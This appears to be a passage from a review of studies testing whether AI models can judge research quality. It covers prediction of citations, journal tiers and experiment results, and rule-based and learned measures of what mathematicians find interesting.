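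These ranges overlap, so the whole 13-point gain could come from consistency, though that would be an unlikely coincidence. If the same share of failures came from answers that changed with the order of the projects before and after training, at least half of the gain, 6.5 points, would come from better choices. Consistency is useful, because advice shouldn't depend on which project is mentioned first. But it isn't knowledge of science, so the 56.6-point gain may overstate how much the model learned about science.

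### Merit, visibility and fashion

People may cite a paper because it introduces a tool that many people need, comes from a famous laboratory, or belongs to a field that thousands of people have just entered. A model could learn to predict citations from these factors without learning which ideas are good.

An example from Tong and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell whether a model is judging a paper's value or predicting the attention it will get. Their model compared a new training algorithm for language models with a method for generating training data, released a week apart, and correctly chose the algorithm. Its reasoning was that optimisation algorithms stay useful for longer than data pipelines do. That is a sensible argument about value, but several of the algorithm's authors also worked on Alibaba's widely used Qwen models. Work from such a team gets attention that the same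 idea from an unknown group would not, so the choice would have been correct on either ground.

Tong and colleagues answer this objection with two sets of controlled comparisons. In 541 pairs, both papers were in the same subfield, were published in the same quarter and had the same computer-science professor as an author. In another 245 pairs, the titles and abstracts were close in meaning, as measured by the angle between vectors that a program computed from the text. Training improved the two Qwen3 models by 8.3 to 11.8 points on both sets.

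This is good evidence that the models learned more than which professors and broad topics do well. The gains are smaller than the same models' gains of 19.2 and 13.0 points on the main test, so recognising successful professors and topics may explain part of those larger gains. The pairs with a shared professor could also have narrower citation gaps, which would make them harder. The controls don't rule out other explanations. Two papers by the same professor can differ in co-authors, team size and computing power, and the abstract often reveals how much computing power was used. Two papers with similar abstracts can still differ in how well they fit that year's research trends.

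Fame might help more directly if a model has read about the winning paper. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of which people and projects language models recognise, notes that leading models recall highly cited work disproportionately. But memory alone seems to be a weak guide. In *LLM-Metrics* (2026), the strength of a model's memory of a paper correlated at only 0.15 with the paper's citations. Dedicated citation predictors do far better, and one, ForeCite, reaches 0.83 on biomedical papers. Researchers had built such predictors before anyone described the task as scientific taste, and some of the predictors explicitly use author networks and early citations.

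Tong and colleagues also defend citations on principle. They draw on David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and treat long-run citations as the research community's verdict. The argument has some force, since a paper that thousands of researchers build on has mattered to them. But Hume's judges assessed the work itself, and a researcher may cite a paper only because they need a reference for a standard method. Reviewers do try to assess the work, and among papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2014, their scores had almost no relation to later citations.

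A more basic problem, even if citations measured value perfectly, is that abstracts usually report results. When an abstract reports that a method beat all its rivals, the model's input includes the outcome as well as the idea. Scientific Judge therefore mostly assesses finished work, which is useful for deciding what to read but easier than judging an untested idea.

### Citations without the results

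In one small, early-stage test, language models compared papers without seeing their results. The test's developers collected 38 papers from the first three months of 2024, all proposing reinforcement-learning methods to make language models better at maths, coding and reasoning. They ranked the papers by citation velocity, the number of citations a paper gains per month, measured over its first 15 months. They chose this measure because it favours work that speeds up other people's research. A language model reduced each abstract to a paragraph about the technical approach, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 then compared the paragraphs two at a time. The developers turned these choices into a ranking with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, and checked how well it correlated with the citation ranking.

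All three models performed about equally poorly. Their performance changed little whether the developers asked which project to pursue, which would gain citations fastest, or which had done so. Longer summaries of the methods, available for 25 of the papers, did not help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 only when it read the papers' full introductions and methods sections, which often discuss the results.

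The missing results are only one possible reason for the large contrast with the 80% scores of Scientific Judge and GPT-5.4. Every paper in the smaller test had at least 20 citations and belonged to the same narrow area, so the models could not gain by spotting obviously minor papers or popular topics. With 38 papers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.3 to be distinguishable from zero, so chance could also hide a modest ability. Citation velocity also favours methods that others can reuse at once, so a theoretical paper that changed the field's thinking after five years would rank near the bottom.

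### Four tiers of journals

Gong and colleagues used journal placement because it records a decision made when a work was new. They sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers, called exceptional, strong, fair and limited. In management, specialists on the team assigned 19 journals to tiers directly. They rated the *Academy of Management Journal* and five others exceptional, for example, and the *Journal of Managerial Psychology* limited. In the other seven fields, experts nominated journals and the team checked the nominations against journal rankings and citation metrics. The tiers in those fields therefore depend partly on each journal's average citations, although Gong and colleagues object to using citations to judge single papers.

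A language model then turned each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words, without the results, the journal or the authors' names. Judging such a pitch is much closer to judging an idea in advance than reading an abstract is. Gong and colleagues say they also removed the methods, but they instructed the extracting model to give the approach, and their sample pitches include it. One pitch is for a study of how employers see job applicants who list video gaming on a CV, and it includes the design, an experiment comparing gaming with volleyball at two levels of skill. Judges could therefore take the study design into account, as they would with a real proposal.

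Gong and colleagues took small existing models and trained them further (fine-tuned them) on labelled pitches, separately for each field, using 2,094 to 5,593 pitches per field. They tested the models on articles published after June 2025. The share of pitches that the best model in each field placed in the right tier ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing. Before fine-tuning, the same models scored close to chance in every field.

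Management was the only field in which people also took the test. Gong and colleagues recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members and 174 junior researchers to judge the 120 management pitches (30 from each tier). They also tested 11 frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of March 2026.

| Judge | Pitches placed in the right tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Frontier models, average of 11 | 31.1% |
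| Junior researchers, individual average | 31.7% |
| Experts, individual average | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best frontier model | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Experts, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Four fine-tuned models | 55.0% to 59.2% |

The best fine-tuned model, with only 4 billion parameters, beat the experts' majority vote by 17.6 points. The gap is too large to be luck, but the comparison favors the model in several ways.

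Each of the 48 experts judged only eight pitches, so each majority vote came from about three people. The vote was tied on 31 of the 120 pitches, which Gong and colleagues left out. The junior researchers supplied about 21 ratings per pitch. When the team cut the junior panel to the experts' size, its majority-vote score fell from 40.8% to 36.1%, which suggests that a larger expert panel would have scored somewhat higher than 41.6%. The median expert finished in about 15 minutes, or roughly two minutes per pitch, and ten of the 48 averaged less than one minute per pitch. Leaving those ten out did not improve the vote.

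A more important difference is that the model had seen 4,479 examples of where Gong and colleagues draw the lines between tiers, and the experts had seen none. The experts' exact labels agreed barely more than chance, but their agreement was clearly better (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31) when near misses earned partial credit. They seem to have shared a rough sense of which pitches were better, which exact matching gives no credit for, but disagreed about how good a pitch must be to count as "strong".

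### Why frontier models bunched their answers

The frontier models had the same problem, but more severely. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 87% of the management pitches "strong". Grok 4.1 Fast used mostly "strong" and "exceptional", and GPT-5.5, tested two months later, used only "strong" and "fair". Six of the original 11 models never rated a pitch "limited".

Giving too many pitches the same rating limits a model's score, however well it can judge them. With 30 pitches in each of four tiers, a model that always gives the same answer scores 25%, and one that uses only two tiers can score at most 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 rated about 104 pitches "strong", and at most 30 of those ratings could be right, so it could not have scored above about 38% even if all its other answers were correct.

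Gong and colleagues blame the models' training on human preferences, which tends to make them agreeable and generous. The wording of the task may also have contributed. The instructions defined a "limited" idea as one that lacks both novelty and usefulness, but every pitch came from an article that had passed peer review at an established journal, so a careful judge might think that few of them lack both. Gong and colleagues tried two other wordings, one of which described the tiers by lists of journals, but neither closed the gap with the fine-tuned models.

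The gap was much smaller when the models did not have to name a tier. GPT-5.2 picked the better of two management pitches 78.7% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.3%, compared with 84.3% for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and 76.0% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. The frontier models could evidently rank these ideas fairly well, and most of their failure on the main test came from misplacing the boundaries between tiers. Fine-tuning improved GPT-4.1's ranking by about 8 points, much less than the gain of around 30 points that the four-tier scores suggest.

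### Direct fine-tuning against written reasoning

Scientific Judge learns by writing out its reasoning and receiving a reward. Gong and colleagues tried a similar method on the management pitches, and it scored 40.3%, lower than any of their directly fine-tuned models. Training took up to about a week on eight processors, whereas the best fine-tuned model needed roughly an hour on one.

Direct fine-tuning involves no reasoning at all. The model reads a pitch and gives a probability to each of the four labels, and training lowers

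loss = −log(probability of the correct tier)

The loss is 2.3 if the model assigns the correct tier a probability of 10%, and 0.5 if it assigns 60%. In the reinforcement-learning version, the model wrote an argument and then named a tier. It received a reward of 1 for the right tier, 0.3 for a neighbouring tier and 0 for any other. It also received 0 if its argument pointed to a different tier from its answer.

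Gong and colleagues' proposed explanation is that editors recognise a good idea without being able to say exactly how, so a model that has to justify its judgement in words loses what it could have learned from examples. They cite psychological research in which people made worse choices after analysing their reasons. Their test of GPT-5.5 fits this explanation, since the model scored 32.3% across all eight fields when it answered immediately and 31.2% after extended reasoning.

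The two methods also differ in ways unrelated to putting judgement into words. Training with rewards gives a model feedback only on the answers it tries, so a model that almost never answers "limited" rarely gets rewarded for that answer when it is correct. Direct fine-tuning shows the model the correct tier every time. Gong and colleagues tried to make up for this gap in reward training by giving the model hints on hard pitches.

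Their reward also favours the middle tiers. If a model cannot tell which tier a pitch belongs to, its expected reward is 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.325 for answering "exceptional" and 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40 for answering "strong", because that tier has another on each side. Answering "strong" or "fair" therefore maximises its expected reward, which encourages the same bunching that hurt the frontier models.

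The result is stronger evidence against this set-up than against written reasoning in general. Tong and colleagues got large gains from rewarded reasoning, using about 160 times as many examples and a task with only two possible answers, both of which a model will try without hints. A fair test would train the same model both ways on the same pairs.

### What a journal tier rewards

Journals have specialities, and a pitch can reveal the speciality even when it doesn't name the journal. This is a serious problem in psychology, the field with the highest score. The "fair" tier there includes journals of happiness, positive psychology and ageing. The "limited" tier includes journals of infant psychology and of religion and spirituality, and the "strong" tier includes a journal of research methods. A model could place many pitches correctly by learning that pitches about happiness are "fair"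 and pitches about statistics are "strong", without being able to judge whether a study is worth doing.

The results in economics fit this suspicion. The two lower tiers contain many specialised journals, in fields such as economic history, health, agriculture and insurance, and the best model found 74% to 80% of their articles with few false alarms. It recognised only 46% of the articles from the top tier, which consists of five journals that publish all kinds of economics. The results in management are less clear-cut, because the best model found 80% of the exceptional pitches. But the only management journal devoted to strategy is in the top tier, while those devoted to human resources, leadership and personnel psychology are all in lower tiers.

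Gong and colleagues reply that if surface cues gave away the tier, their models would not have been at chance before fine-tuning. But a model can't connect the topic of happiness with the "fair" tier until it has seen labelled examples. Their own work also gives the objection some support, since they dropped a version of the instructions that listed journals because the frontier models used topic and style to guess where an article had appeared. A fine-tuned model may do the same without writing it down. Matching pitches by topic across tiers, as Tong and colleagues did with abstracts, would show how much of the score doesn't depend on topic.

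The experts and the models were also right about the same pitches less often than one would expect if both were tracking quality. On the 89 pitches where the experts' vote was not tied, at least one of the two, the experts or a pair of fine-tuned models, was right 77.5% of the time. If their successes were unrelated, that figure would be 77.1%, assuming the pair was as accurate on these pitches as on all 120, where it scored 60.8%. The sample is small, and experts can miss what a model finds, but the pitches the experts judged correctly were apparently no easier for the models.

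Topic affects judgements of quality outside this study too. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a small version of ChatGPT rated theoretical biology, such as genetics, relatively higher than clinical studies of patients. Experts' scores also differ systematically between topics. Sometimes a whole topic is more promising, so it would be wrong to ignore topic altogether. But marking down two studies of happiness for their topic doesn't help a reader choose between them.

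Gong and colleagues treat the tiers only as a proxy, and accept that models trained on them may inherit a bias against novel work and in favour of dominant schools of thought. A good idea may also end up in a minor journal because its authors carried it out badly. Gong and colleagues argue that such noise affects every judge equally, so comparisons between judges remain valid. This holds for random noise, but not for a regular preference for certain topics or designs. A model trained on the tiers can learn that preference and score higher as a result, while an expert who ignores it to judge the idea will score lower. A model could therefore beat experts at predicting journals and still be worse than they are at judging ideas.

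They propose using the models only to sort submissions, dealing quickly with those where a model is most confident and leaving the uncertain ones to human reviewers.

### An index with seven parts

A third approach combines several kinds of published record into one score. In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) rated 300 papers from physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, medicine and finance on a 0–100 scale and asked ten models to reproduce the ratings.

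| Part of the index | Weight |
|---|---|
| Citations | 29.5% |
| Prestige of the journal | 15.3% |
| New combinations of concepts | 12.9% |
| Breadth of the references | 11.8% |
| Difference in meaning from earlier work | 11.6% |
| Number of authors and countries | 10.1% |
| Disruptiveness, or how far a paper breaks with earlier literature | 8.9% |

More than half of the index comes from citations, journal prestige and the make-up of the team. Gao and colleagues print a sample record for a 1998 physics paper on cooling trapped atoms, which scores 79 for disruptiveness but 14 for its team, and 46.4 overall. The same science from a large international team would score up to 55.1.

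The weights come from how well each part predicts citations and journal prestige in 998 papers on quantum physics. Novelty therefore counts only as far as it correlated with citations and journal prestige in one branch of physics. Team size gets most of its weight from predicting journal prestige, and the statistical model used for that prediction explained just 17% of the variation in prestige among new papers. Gao and colleagues justify the method by saying that citations and journals shape a paper's reputation in practice. They list using the same weights for six fields as one of the study's main limitations.

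Models could answer from memory, search the web, or use nine tools that looked up facts about the paper, including its citation count, its journal and its authors' countries. The tools raised Qwen 3.8 Max's score from 28.1 to 51.8 and Claude Fable 5's from 27.6 to 47.0, on a 100-point scale based on the size of the errors. Web search helped much less. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 19.2 to 10.6 with the tools because it began to rate papers far too low.

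A model can be expected to reproduce a score better after looking up some of its components. On the components closest to a judgement of the idea itself (new combinations of concepts, difference from earlier work and disruptiveness), the correlation between the models' scores and the index was near zero, with or without tools. The formulas for these components may be poor measures of originality, in which case the low correlation does not show that the models judge badly. Gao and colleagues suggest adding ratings by human experts, which would help to tell whether the models or the formulas are at fault.

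A score is easier to interpret when it covers only one kind of success. *SciImpact* (2026) tests each kind separately, for example with questions about which of two papers won a best-paper award. The people who give awards are at least trying to choose the best work, though they too have usually seen the results and may know who the authors are.

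## Predicting which research idea will work before it is tested

Citations and journal tiers reflect how people received a finished piece of work. Experiments provide a narrower but more direct measure, because they show which of two ideas did better when researchers tried both. A judge that could predict the result would save researchers from having to test the worse idea.

### Real results and altered ones

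For *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built an early test called BrainBench. They took abstracts from a neuroscience journal and made a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different result. Neuroscientists and language models then had to pick the real one. The researchers measured each version's perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a model, and counted the less surprising version as the model's choice. The models beat the neuroscientists, and a model with extra training on neuroscience papers did better still.

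A model can pass a prediction test without reading as a scientist does. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text in reverse order did as well as those trained in the usual order. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same, and also found that larger models did better with either order. People still noticed things that the models missed. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* found that adding a human to a team of models always improved its accuracy when more confident judgements were given more weight.

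Wen and colleagues consider BrainBench too easy, since even a small fine-tuned model scores above 80%. The test also differs from choosing a project, because one of the two versions contains the true finding and the judge only has to recognise it.

### Rival ideas from the same paper

Wen and colleagues built a test from pairs of research ideas, with the results left out. They used a language model to extract the ideas and their scores, and paired ideas only within a paper, because experiments in different papers may use different data or settings. They took the description of each rival method from the paper that introduced it, because authors often describe rival methods briefly or unflatteringly. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers, and the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5% over four rounds of rechecking. Every test pair includes at least one idea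 published after 1 June 2024, the training cutoff of GPT-4.1, the model they used.

In their system, GPT-4.1 first searches the literature. It writes queries about the two ideas or their components, summarises up to 15 papers per query from before the cut-off date, and discards the irrelevant ones. On 600 of the pairs, summaries of whole papers raised its order-consistent accuracy from 42.0% to 53.0%. Abstracts alone lowered it to 38.8%, because they biased the model towards older ideas.

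Fine-tuning on 6,000 earlier pairs made a much bigger difference, raising accuracy on the full test set from 51.9% to 77%. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so the pairs probably contain no simple cue that any model could learn. As with the citation models, some of the gain may come from more consistent answers across the two orders, since the score of 51.9% before fine-tuning is compatible with 52% to 76% accuracy in a single order.

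Wen and colleagues also tested 25 specialists on 45 harder pairs, with five specialists for each of five topics in language processing. Each specialist spent about nine minutes on a pair. The system scored 64.4% on these pairs, compared with 48.9% for the specialists' majority vote. The scoring favoured the specialists, who saw each pair in only one order, but the system's lead was seven pairs, which could be due to chance.

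Wen and colleagues also took the score of the best researcher on each topic, chosen after seeing the scores, and got 60%, which they call a ceiling for human performance. If five people tossed coins on nine pairs, the best of them would get about 69% on average. So even with this selection, the researchers' answers show no sign of skill on these pairs. The system may have beaten people who were effectively guessing, which is weak evidence of how it would compare with experts on questions where their experience helps.

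### Looking for shortcuts

Authors usually publish new methods that beat older ones, so a model could score well by picking whichever idea seems newer. However, the system was about as accurate when the older idea had won. It slightly favoured longer descriptions, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead it much.

Wen and colleagues looked for cues they had not thought of by having a language model propose 500 differences between the ideas the system favoured and those it rejected. They kept the 289 that split the test pairs evenly enough to check. On average, the system scored 81.3% when the cue pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it did not. Some cues mattered more, such as how specialised an idea was for a particular task. They point out that it may be harder for anyone to tell when a specialised idea will fail. They accept that the system may still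 rely on superficial features they did not find.

### Leaderboards and written explanations

A much smaller model can learn to do this too. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas, 869 of them for testing. The pairs come from the language-processing leaderboards of Papers with Code, a now-defunct website that ranked published methods by their benchmark scores. The labels in the earlier study combine several benchmarks, but each label here covers only one, so a method can win on one benchmark and lose on another without making the label ambiguous.

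Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was trained in two versions, one that gave only its answer and one that wrote an explanation first. The table gives order-consistent accuracy, for which chance is 25%. The middle columns group the pairs by the difference between the two methods' scores.

| Model | Small gap | Medium gap | Large gap | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, with reasoning | 15.4% | 27.1% | 26.1% | 25.3% |
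| GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting | 61.9% | 61.3% | 56.0% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain first | 64.6% | 79.2% | 83.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to answer directly | 70.9% | 85.6% | 84.6% | 77.1% |

The trained models did better when the gap between two ideas' leaderboard scores was larger, as one would expect of a competent judge. But almost all of them also favoured newer ideas in the pairs with the largest gaps. Leaderboard scores rise over the years, so a large gap often separates an old method from a recent one, and a model can choose correctly by guessing which is newer. Mule and colleagues reply, correctly, that newer ideas are often stronger, but this doesn't help anyone choose between two proposals made this year.

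This is also a weaker test of forecasting, because the training and test ideas come from the same years and the model may have read about the test ideas during its original training. On more recent leaderboards from other fields, every trained version of the model scored below 50%.

The two versions of Qwen3-8B allow a comparison that the journal-tier study did not, because both were trained on the same kind of pairs, one to answer directly and the other to explain its choice first. The version that answered directly was more accurate by about six points. Wen and colleagues found a larger difference, with GPT-4.1 falling to 48% when they fine-tuned it on its own written reasoning. Explaining a choice before making it seems to reduce accuracy somewhat, though far less when training rewards correct answers than when the model only imitates explanations.

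A user might accept that drawback in return for reasons to check, but the reasons can be uninformative. To get coherent explanations, Mule and colleagues first showed the model 170 examples from papers explaining why one method had beaten another. Without these examples, the model scored 72.7% but stopped giving explanations partway through training. When they penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences. Another version started with the examples but began to give reasons such as one idea being more recent, even when neither description gave a date. Its accuracy was also 71.4%. The reward depended only on the answer and the format, so training did not favour good reasons over bad ones. *Predictive Credit* (2026) uses a better test, comparing forecasts of the same experiment with and without a given explanation.

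### The ideas that papers leave out

Both sets of pairs come from published work, which is a selected sample of the ideas that researchers try. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 new methods against the standard one, finds that three do better and publishes only those three. A judge that always picks the new method would score 100% on the published comparisons but 15% on all 20.

The check on older winners rules out this crude strategy for the system that Wen and colleagues built, but it cannot rule out subtler selection effects. The losing ideas in published pairs are mostly methods respectable enough to compare against, and the scores come from authors who have more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. A model can learn which methods win under those conditions without learning to recognise an attractive idea that will fail.

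Wen and colleagues tested their system on 33 unpublished comparisons between a new idea and an existing method. The ideas came from an earlier project in which researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each proposal, some written by people and some by AI. The system was right on 21 comparisons (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. The score is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the existing method won, because always choosing the existing method would score well if most of the new ideas failed.

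### Tests that include failures

AI research agents provide larger samples because they record their failures as well as their successes. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) used 1,000 pairs of alternative solutions from an agent's earlier attempts at machine-learning tasks. The better solution in each pair was the one that led to the higher score, either directly or after further changes. Without fine-tuning, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each picked the better solution 65% to 67% of the time. The agent had spent more effort on solutions with good early scores, so the labels partly favor those solutions.

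Pilot experiments helped much more than combining models did. A model that read all three models' reasoning before choosing reached 69%, while a judge given five minutes for pilot experiments reached 79%, and one given four hours reached 84%. A pilot experiment already partly tests the idea, but researchers also try ideas on a small scale before committing to them.

A score forecast shows how much better a model expects one idea to be than another, which a choice between the two does not. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to forecast the score that a change to a working program would produce. Three models proposed 288 changes for eight old machine-learning competitions, then implemented and ran them. Half were meant to improve the score. The other half were plausible changes that the proposing model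 expected to worsen it, so the sample contains many failures. Score changes are measured in standard deviations of the score changes on the same task.

| Model | Variation explained (R²) | Right direction | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
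| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The models that proposed the changes moved the score in the direction they intended at most about 74% of the time. Opus 5.5's 82% is therefore higher than it could have reached just by inferring what each proposer intended. Its predictions were much better on some tasks than others, with an R² of 0.94 for detecting abusive comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

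On average, the changes turned out smaller than each model predicted. The last column shows this with a figure below 1 for every model, calculated by dividing R² by the figure in the fourth column. Someone deciding what to run needs this figure to know how large a change to expect after seeing a prediction. Bansal and colleagues conclude from the fourth column that every model underestimates large changes, but any forecaster who is unsure should predict less than the largest changes that occur, because some of those are partly due to luck.

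Random variation between runs also limits how accurately any judge can predict an experiment's result. *TasteVal* (2026) estimates this limit for a similar task by running 24 experiments nine times each with different random starting points. Models have closed half of the gap between the error of a simple forecast that the score will not change and the smallest possible error. If the trend since GPT-4 Turbo continues, they will close 90% of it by October 2030.

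Giving a model access to past results can improve its predictions faster than waiting for a better model. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments on training and running AI models, and asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effects of changes it had not seen. The correlation between its ranking and the true one averaged 0.51 without records of earlier experiments on the same system and 0.77 with them. For bell-shaped data, these correlations correspond to ordering roughly 68% and 79% of pairs correctly.

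Wang and colleagues compared 13 models on one of these systems. The weakest model with records of past experiments (0.64) beat the strongest without them (0.62), and raising Opus 5's reasoning from low to maximum added only 0.04. Much of the apparent good judgement here is knowledge of how one particular system responds to changes. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping records of experiments that brought no improvement, which published papers tend to omit.

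### Experiments outside computing

Models do less well at predicting laboratory results, although the scores are not directly comparable. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Fifteen models, the newest of them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered 14% to 26% correctly without web access. Experts working in their own specialities got about 20%. Multiple-choice questions with three or four options make up 40% of the test, so guessing on those alone would earn 10 to 13 points. Giving the models relevant background facts chosen by experts raised their scores by only about 3 points.

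Such predictions are still hard for newer models with far more resources. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents eight hours, a powerful processor and web access to rank experiments by their results. One task was to order 13 versions of a chemical reaction, each with a different additive, by how much product they gave. On 100 tasks from published papers, average rank correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.48, which corresponds to ordering very roughly 58% to 66% of pairs correctly. GPT-6 Astra did no better at its maximum reasoning setting than at medium, although it typically took almost five times as long.

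The agents' rankings agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). The agents often assumed that an effect would rise or fall steadily with some property, or calculated a quantity that was easy to compute but did not determine the result. Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

These tasks were also selected, but in the opposite direction. Tu and colleagues left out experiments whose results followed a simple trend, and chose most of the published tasks partly for their difficulty. They judged difficulty mainly by GPT-6 Astra's scores in a pilot. The agents would probably do better on a laboratory's routine questions. On 16 further tasks from unpublished experiments, which the team chose without looking at any model's scores, 12 of the 13 agents still ranked the results better than chance.

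In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments whose designs had been registered in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked. GPT-4 simulated the participants' answers, and the effects calculated from them matched the real ones about as well as pooled human forecasts did. The match remained strong for studies that were not yet public when the model's training data ended. But the predicted effects were about twice the real size, as Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary. Combining GPT-4's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone.

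### When the better score is not the better idea

In the pairs that Wen and colleagues collected, a method that narrowly beats the other on three of five benchmarks counts as better, even if it costs ten times as much to run or yields no new insight.

One change that Bansal and colleagues tested greatly improved the score but would be useless in practice. The competition was to predict which requests for a free pizza on an internet forum would succeed. Claude Fable 5.1 proposed telling the program whether the data named the person who had given the pizza. Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96 standard deviations, and the actual improvement was 2.75. But the data can name a giver only if somebody has already granted the request, so the change would not help predict whether a new request will succeed.

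## What mathematicians find interesting and whether models agree

Lean can check every step of a mathematical proof, which settles whether the theorem is true. But a computer could also derive true statements from the axioms forever, and mathematicians would want to read only a tiny fraction of them. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to capture what makes a statement interesting, first by writing rules and more recently by learning from people's ratings and choices.

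### Scoring interest by rule

Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM (Automated Mathematician) started from 115 basic concepts, such as sets, and used 242 rules of thumb to invent and explore new ones. As many as 4,000 tasks could be waiting at once, so AM scored them and did the most interesting first. Colton, Bundy and Walsh list some of its rules in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*. A concept became more interesting if AM had reached it by more than one route, or if all its examples shared a rare property. It became dull if AM had found few examples after several attempts. AM arrived in this way at prime numbers and at Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes.

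However, Lenat supplied much of AM's taste. A user could interrupt AM and name a concept, which marked it as interesting. Of the 43 rules for scoring a concept, 33 only transferred interest from elsewhere, such as from a closely related concept. If Lenat showed an interest in division, AM became much more likely to reach the number of divisors, and then the primes, which have exactly two divisors.

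Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti (1988) makes conjectures about graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. A typical conjecture is that one numerical property of a graph is never larger than another. Millions of such statements are true but useless, so Graffiti uses the Dalmatian heuristic, which accepts a new upper bound only if it is tighter than every earlier bound on at least one graph in the program's database.

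Suppose the property is the number of colours needed to paint the nodes so that no two joined nodes share a colour, and Graffiti already has two upper bounds for it.

| | Graph A | Graph B | Graph C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours needed | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| First existing bound | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Second existing bound | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| New bound P | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| New bound Q | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Both new bounds hold on all three graphs. Graffiti keeps P because P gives 4 on graph B, where the best existing bound gives 5. It rejects Q because Q is weaker than the best existing bound on every graph.

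The test detects whether a conjecture adds information about these graphs, but not whether anyone cares about the property it describes, such as the number of colours a graph needs. Fajtlowicz made that judgement himself by giving Graffiti properties that graph theorists already cared about, leaving out conjectures he could easily prove and sending promising ones to specialists. More than 60 papers have investigated Graffiti's conjectures.

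Colton's own program, HR (1997), scored a conjecture as surprising if it equated two concepts built from mostly different ingredients. HR found 14 integer sequences that were missing from the encyclopedia from which Adamczewski later took open conjectures. Here too, the user set the weight of each measure.

Colton and colleagues explain why such scores are crude. A program has to score a concept as soon as it invents it, but mathematicians may take much longer to find out what the concept is good for. They suggest that Fermat's last theorem could have ended up in the appendix of a textbook if it had been easier to prove. The same measurement can also lead to opposite judgements. One program might discard the concept of even primes for having too few examples, while another might report as interesting that 2 is the only one.

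Many newer programs rely on a single measure of interestingness, such as the length of a proof divided by the length of the statement. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) points out that a routine calculation can give a short statement a long proof, whereas Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) had a language model write and revise the scoring rules. Their system keeps the rules that lead to more discoveries and doesn't check them against what mathematicians choose to work on.

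### Ratings of contest problems

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, compared models with people directly. They recruited 63 people online who had studied some university-level mathematics. Each person thought about each of ten problems for at least a minute and rated how interesting and how difficult it was, from 0 to 100. The ten came from a set of 18, most of which were taken or adapted from American school contests. Twelve models rated the same 18 problems, 20 times each.

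The models' average ratings explained 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. When the team split the people into two random halves, one half's averages explained 72% of the variation in the other's. The best models therefore predicted the average about as well as another group of people would. The comparison slightly favored the models, because they were predicting an average over everyone, which is less noisy than an average over half.

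This agreement may not require much taste. The problems ranged from 28 + 13 to a hard system of equations, so a model could agree fairly well with people just by recognising which ones were trivial. Consistent with this, difficulty explained more than 80% of the variation in interest ratings for ten of the twelve models, compared with an average of 47% for individual people. Some of this gap may arise because one person's single ratings are noisier than a model's average over many answers.

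The models did much worse at matching how widely people's ratings varied. Mishra and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the ratings would have to move to turn one set into the other. If three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80 and a model rates it 50 three times, the averages are identical but the distance is (30 + 0 + 30) ÷ 3 = 20. Two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. Eleven of the models were between 15.6 and 21.9 points from the people, and only Mistral 7B, a small and fairly old model, came close to the human figure, at 12.4.

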